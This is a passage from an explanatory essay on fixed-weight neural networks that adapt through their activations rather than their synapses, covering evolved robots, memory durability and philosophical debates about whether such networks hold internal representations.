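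Later work with larger networks gave a similar result. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* describes a 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to set the weights of a recurrent network over many "two-armed bandit" tasks. In each task, the network chose repeatedly between two actions with unknown probabilities of reward. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network a new task, and it still adapted its choices to the rewards. Each task had a different pair of probabilities, so the network had to do more than recognise one of two familiar situations.

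### Why a continuous memory is harder to keep

The two kinds of machine differ in how well they can generalise and how long they can remember, and a single neuron is enough to illustrate why. The one-neuron memory described earlier had a self-connection of weight 10 and a bias of −5. If the weight is reduced to 4 and the bias to −2, the two stable states merge into one, at an activation of 2. Near that point the feedback almost exactly balances the leak. If $u$ is the distance from it, then approximately

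$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{u^3}{12}$$

For small $u$ the right-hand side is tiny, so the neuron's value decays very slowly. A distance of 1 takes about 19 time constants to shrink to one half, and about 73 more to shrink to one quarter. Without feedback, each halving would take 0.7 time constants. The neuron can temporarily hold any value in this neighbourhood, so it can store a new temperature as easily as a familiar one.

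This depends on precise weights. If the self-connection is 5 per cent weaker, with the bias adjusted to match, small values decay with a time constant of 20. If it is 5 per cent stronger, the neuron again has two stable states, about 0.8 above and below the middle, and every stored value slowly moves to one of them. The neuron then permanently stores only whether the original value was high or low.

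A finite state machine's memory is therefore more durable but less detailed than a continuous one. Small disturbances have no lasting effect, because the activations return to the nearest stable state. But a machine with five evenly spaced memory states for a range of 10 degrees can record a temperature only to within 1 degree. A continuous memory has no such limit on its precision, but each disturbance leaves a small error that nothing corrects.

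An evolved network has to keep a continuous value only until the test, so its memory can be imperfect. A plain slow neuron with a time constant of 100 still holds 90 per cent of its activation after 10 units of time. If the test always comes after the same delay, the rest of the network can compensate for the loss. But if the delay varies, a high temperature encountered long ago can leave the same activation as a moderate one encountered recently, and the network needs other information to distinguish them. How long a continuous memory appears to last in such an experiment therefore depends a good deal on the delays used during evolution.

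### Is "Hebbian" the right word?

In current robotics, "Hebbian" usually refers to a mechanism. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, use it for networks whose weights change by a local rule based on averages of the activity on both sides of each connection. These weights can settle at fixed values or repeat in a cycle. By this usage, and by that of Montague and Sejnowski, the fixed-weight networks of Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey are not Hebbian.

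Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey wrote that their networks "perform Hebbian learning behavior", which describes what the networks do. The survey *Learning and evolution* uses a more cautious phrase for the earlier fixed-weight networks of Yamauchi and Beer, the "external appearance" of reinforcement learning. "Appearance" is too weak if it suggests that the networks learned nothing, but it is a fair warning against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour.

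The illustrative circuit lies between the two uses of "Hebbian". It follows a Hebbian equation with forgetting, so it resembles a plastic network in more than its behaviour. But the quantity that changes belongs to a whole neuron, whereas Hebb's idea places it in the connection between the two associated things. It seems best to call the behaviour Hebbian and describe the mechanism separately.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. The robots in Di Paolo's *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* had plastic synapses, yet what they learned depended on reaching the right pattern of activity rather than the right set of weights. To find out where a network stores an association, one can train it, reset all its activations to their starting values and then present one stimulus alone. An association stored in changed weights survives the reset, but a fixed-weight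 network loses it because the reset makes the network identical to an untrained one.

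## Do the results show that memory needs neither changed synapses nor internal representations?

Di Paolo cited the robots of Tuci and colleagues as evidence that learning does not need synaptic plasticity. Harvey cited them against the idea that a brain has to work with internal representations, which are things inside an agent that stand for things outside it. These claims are independent, because a network could hold a representation in its activations without changing its weights, or change its weights without representing anything. The evidence for the claim about synapses is much stronger.

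### What a working example can refute

The landmark robots are an existence proof in Harvey's sense. They show that an agent can change its behaviour usefully and lastingly through experience without changes to its connections. The difficulty of evolving them doesn't weaken this proof.

Others had produced such examples before the Sussex group. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the idea of "fixed-weight learning" to Cotter, Conwell and Younger in the early 1990s. It credits Hochreiter and colleagues with showing in 2001 that a trained recurrent network could learn new regression problems from examples. Yamauchi and Beer's sequence learners predate that demonstration. The Sussex group added a complete agent, in which evolution determined what to remember and what to treat as success.

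A robot can't show whether animals store what they learn in their synapses. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* states that long-term plasticity is widely regarded as the main physical mechanism of learning and memory, but calls the connection between plasticity and learning "less certain" than plasticity itself. The connection is hard to establish partly because experimenters struggle to follow the strength of even one synapse over time in a living animal, although they can record thousands of neurons at once.

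The argument therefore rests partly on models, which gives the fixed-weight networks a modest bearing on biology. A model with plastic synapses that learns as an animal does shows that plasticity could be the cause of the animal's learning. If a fixed-weight model learns the same thing, we can't tell from the animal's behaviour alone which explanation is right.

### Is the dispute only about the word "learning"?

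Connectionists usually reserve the word "learning" for weight changes, but this usage need not imply anything about behaviour. The survey *Learning and evolution* follows it, but accepts that adaptive change can also come from activations, from the network's architecture or from the organism's sensors and motors. It leaves open how these kinds of change differ in function.

Even if both sides stopped using the word "learning", they would still disagree about how long the effect of experience lasts, how much the agent can store, and what destroys the record. Activations and weights may well differ on these points, and defining "learning" won't settle whether they do.

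Language-model researchers now use "learning" both for changes to a model's weights and for what the model picks up from a prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests a small model separately for "in-context" learning, where the answer is available only in the prompt, and "in-weights" learning, where the prompt omits the answer and the model must rely on its training. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines in-context learning as learning from examples in the prompt without any parameter updates. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues showed that the prompt's effect on one block of a language model is mathematically equivalent to a small change in some of the block's weights, although the stored weights stay the same.

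### How long, and how much?

Long-term synaptic changes can last for hours, days or years, but activations fade much sooner unless something maintains them. The spiking neurons in Di Paolo's *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* had membrane time constants of 10 to 40 milliseconds. Even at 40 milliseconds, a neuron without input loses half of any extra voltage in 28 milliseconds and almost all of it within a second. So a CTRNN neuron that stays active for minutes makes more sense as a model of a group of cells that keep one another active, or of some slower chemical quantity, than as a model of one cell's voltage.

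A group of cells can hold a value for a long time, but only while their activity continues. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient generally keeps old memories. This is strong evidence that people's long-term memories don't consist of ongoing electrical activity. It doesn't prove that synapses store them, because some chemical concentrations, which Harvey counts among the states of a brain, could survive the cooling.

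The shortage of variables in a fixed-weight network also gets worse as the network grows. A fully connected network of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 activations but a million weights, although these numbers don't directly measure usable memory. The frozen network that Wang and colleagues tested on new bandit problems doesn't resolve this problem, because it has to retain little more than a running estimate of which of two actions yields more reward.

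Memory can also depend on plasticity without being stored in the synapses. Di Paolo's robots approached lights, but had to avoid them after hearing a brief sound. Their synapses responded to differences in spike timing of tens of milliseconds, whereas the robots had to remember what they had learned for tens of seconds. Di Paolo found that the final weights carried no information about whether a robot was approaching or avoiding the light, yet the robots performed worse when he fixed the weights. Constant small changes in the synapses sustained the pattern of activity that held the memory.

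An experimenter who had only blocked plasticity in these robots and seen them perform worse might have concluded that the weights stored what the robots had learned. Researchers could make the same mistake with an animal when a drug that blocks plasticity also impairs learning.

### Harvey's argument about representation

Harvey (1992), in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, set out his view of representation ten years before the landmark robots. In his view, a person Q uses a symbol P to represent an object R to a person S, and it is unclear what a claim of representation means if it leaves out Q or S. Q and S normally share a convention, which is arbitrary. Harvey's example was the red traffic light, which he wrote had meant "go" in Mao's China. Similarly, a programmer can use a variable called `pop_size` to represent a population's size to herself and to anyone else who reads the program.

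A neural network contains neurons, connections, activations, weights and update rules, none of which is obviously a Q or an S. An observer can supply them by dividing the network into parts and treating one part, Q, as if it communicated with another, S, through a signal, P. But an observer can usually divide a network in many ways, and what represents what, and to which part, depends on where the boundaries lie. Harvey concluded that saying a network contains internal representations is, at best, shorthand for proposing one such division.

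The experiments don't show that evolved networks have no representations. Harvey pointed out that an observer can divide any network into communicating parts and count whatever passes between them as a representation, though he treated the usefulness of doing so as a separate question. On his definition, any network can be described in terms of representations, so no experiment could prove that memory can exist without them. An experiment can show that the people who built and analysed a robot didn't need to describe it that way.

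After an agent has eaten food at some temperature, the activation of one of its neurons might depend on that temperature. Under Harvey's definition, this activation can represent the temperature if an observer treats the neurons that set the activation as the sender and the neurons that respond to it as the receiver. Another observer could divide the network differently and find no such representation.

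### What the experiments add to the argument

Harvey wrote that analysis of evolved networks typically finds no perception module, no planning module and no obvious place-holders for external objects. This is evidence against the view that an agent must build a model of the world and plan with it before it can act sensibly. He also held that some robots display mental states with no identifiable physical counterpart in the artificial brain, so a full explanation has to include the environment. In a simple case, an agent "remembers" where food is by staying beside it.

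Other networks fit his description less well. In Blynel's maze robot, one neuron's activation was low or high at the end of the first trial, depending on which arm held the reward, and Blynel could make the robot turn left or right by setting that activation. This looks very much like a place-holder for the position of the reward, although nobody designed it. The memory states that Izquierdo and colleagues found in networks for the discrete temperature task look like place-holders too.

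Blynel's test also weakens the inference that, because many divisions are possible, the choice among them belongs to the observer. Separating this neuron from the rest lets an observer predict what the robot will do when someone interferes with it, and an arbitrary division would not. Harvey wrote that a theory is objective when its predictions don't depend on incidental facts about the theorist, such as nationality. By that standard, the claim that this neuron records the position of the reward seems about as objective as most claims in biology. The remaining part of Harvey's argument is his demand that anyone who makes such a claim should specify the parts involved.

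In *Misrepresentations* (2008), Harvey suggested that people arguing about representation use the word in different and often incompatible senses, and that recognising this would save a great deal of time. Other researchers' definitions do differ, and the remembered temperature meets some of them more easily than others.

### Representation measured in bits

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, offered a definition without a sender or a receiver. An agent's internal states represent its environment to the extent that they carry information about it beyond what the sensors currently provide. If $E$ is the state of the environment, $S$ the sensor readings and $M$ the internal states, their measure is equivalent to

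$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

Here $H(E \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, for someone who knows only the sensor readings. $H(E \mid S, M)$ is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the internal states. A camera has no representations in this sense, because its sensor readings fully determine its internal state.

Blynel didn't calculate $R$, but his maze robot illustrates it. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be in either arm and the sensors give the same readings in both cases as the robot reaches the junction. The sensors then leave 1 bit of uncertainty about where the reward is. The memory neuron's state removes that uncertainty, so $R$ is 1 bit.

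Suppose the remembered food temperature is equally likely to be in any of ten one-degree bands. A neuron whose activation identifies the band has an $R$ of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A two-state switch that records whether the food's temperature is in the warmer or cooler half of the range has an $R$ of 1 bit. But while the agent is still at the food's temperature, its sensor already identifies the band, so $R$ is zero. The same activation would count as a representation once the agent moved away, even if nothing inside the network had changed.

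Marstaller and colleagues used the measure on agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a blind spot in the middle, so the agent had to compare readings from different moments. Some agents had an artificial neural network, and others had a "Markov brain", a network of logic gates whose units are either on or off. Evolution set the weights and gates in advance, so an agent could retain information during a trial only in the states of its units.

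After 10,000 generations, 18 of the 200 evolutionary runs with Markov brains had produced an agent that made all 80 test decisions correctly. The best neural networks made 77 correctly. Markov brains with a higher $R$ also tended to be fitter, with a rank correlation of 0.55. For the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which was not significant.

The null result for the neural networks is relevant here because they resemble CTRNNs more closely than the Markov brains do. It may mean that neural networks can do well on this task without much representation in the defined sense. In an earlier experiment with a fixed layout of connections, Marstaller and colleagues found that $R$ stayed roughly constant while fitness rose.

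The measurement could also be inaccurate. Before calculating $R$, Marstaller and colleagues reduced each graded activation to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was negative. They argued that this introduces no bias, but their argument is exact only when the divisions are very fine. A neuron that distinguished ten temperatures would have at most 1 of its 3.3 bits left after this reduction. For networks that store continuous values, a low $R$ obtained this way is weak evidence that they contain little representation.

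This definition, too, depends on an observer, who has to decide which features of the environment belong in $E$. Marstaller and colleagues chose four, including the block's size and direction, and acknowledged that the choice reflected their own view of what was salient. $R$ also counts information that the network never uses. A slow neuron with no route to the motors could have a high $R$ without affecting behaviour, which is why an intervention like Blynel's is a valuable addition.

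### Worms that needed a memory

In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin defended representation using the kind of simple agent that critics of representation favour. Their simulated worms had a single chemical sensor. One reading gives the concentration at the worm's location but not the direction in which the concentration rises, so the worm has to compare the present concentration with an earlier one.

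Mandik and colleagues set the layout of the networks by hand and evolved the weights. Some worms had both a sensor and feedback connections, some had only the sensor, and some had only the feedback connections. Worms with both followed the chemical to food and lived longer, though they learned nothing new in the sense of the landmark task. Worms with a sensor but no feedback did no better than worms without a sensor.

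Mandik and colleagues concluded that the signals in the feedback connections represent past concentrations. They require a representation to carry information about what it represents, meaning that the two reliably correlate. They also require an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves structure, as when the taller of two mercury columns corresponds to the higher of two temperatures. They disagree with Harvey in holding that these are facts about the worm that would be true even if nobody ever described it.

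The experiment shows that the worms needed a memory. Whether that memory is a representation still depends on the definition, since Harvey could accept every result and ask who reads the worm's internal state, as a person reads the mercury in a thermometer. The requirement of isomorphism also excludes very little, and Mandik and colleagues doubted that evolution could produce information-carrying states without it. A stone that gets hotter as the sunshine gets stronger carries information about the sunshine and is isomorphic to it. The worm differs from the stone because its internal state helps to guide its behaviour, and the account seems to depend mostly on that difference.

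A memory of temperature counts as an internal representation if warmer food always leaves a higher activation. A plain slow neuron may not meet this condition because its activation fades, so after varying delays the same activation can correspond to several temperatures. Mandik and colleagues reject accounts that give one state several contents.

### When no part has a job of its own

Wheeler (2005), in *Friends Reunited?*, took a position between these camps. He considered two threats to the idea that inner representations explain intelligent action. One arises when factors outside the nervous system account for much of the flexibility of behaviour, as they do for the agent that stays beside its food. Wheeler thought that the idea could still hold in such cases.

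Wheeler had set out his conditions in an earlier article (2001). The neural system must be the source of at least some of the flexibility, and it must have what he called arbitrariness and homuncularity. Arbitrariness means, roughly, that a state does its job because of the information it carries, so a physically different state could have done the same job. Homuncularity means that the system divides into parts that perform subtasks and communicate with one another.

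These conditions are close to Harvey's arbitrary symbols and communicating parts. But Harvey thought an observer could always find such parts, whereas Wheeler thought some systems don't have them. This is the other threat, which he called continuous reciprocal causation. If the effect of each component depends heavily on what the others are doing, and keeps changing, no component has a stable role that an observer could describe. Wheeler thought it was an empirical bet to assume that nervous systems don't work like this.

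The assumption of functional modularity, that a complex ability breaks down into simpler subtasks, looks riskier for evolved systems, because selection favours networks for what they do, however untidy their internal organisation. Pöyhönen used a simple genetic algorithm to show that evolution can produce designs that violate this assumption.

The fixed-weight network that Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey analysed in 2007 has, to some degree, the feature that worried Wheeler, since its fast neurons alter the slow ones and the slow ones change how the fast ones respond. But a large difference in speed makes the parts easier to separate. A slow neuron is nearly constant over a short period, so an experimenter can hold it at a series of values and observe what the fast neurons do at each. If each value has a consistent effect, the slow neuron has a stable role during that period, and a temperature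 stored in it could meet Wheeler's conditions. If all the neurons change at similar speeds, this method isn't available, and the memory may belong to the network as a whole.

The state machines that Izquierdo and colleagues extracted don't show which of these holds for the temperature learners. A state machine describes the whole network at once. It gives the remembered temperature a definite value, which is enough for Marstaller and colleagues and probably for Mandik and colleagues, but it doesn't locate that value in any part of the network. To apply Wheeler's test, someone would have to interfere with the neurons one at a time, as Blynel did, and check whether any of them keeps the same role when the others change.
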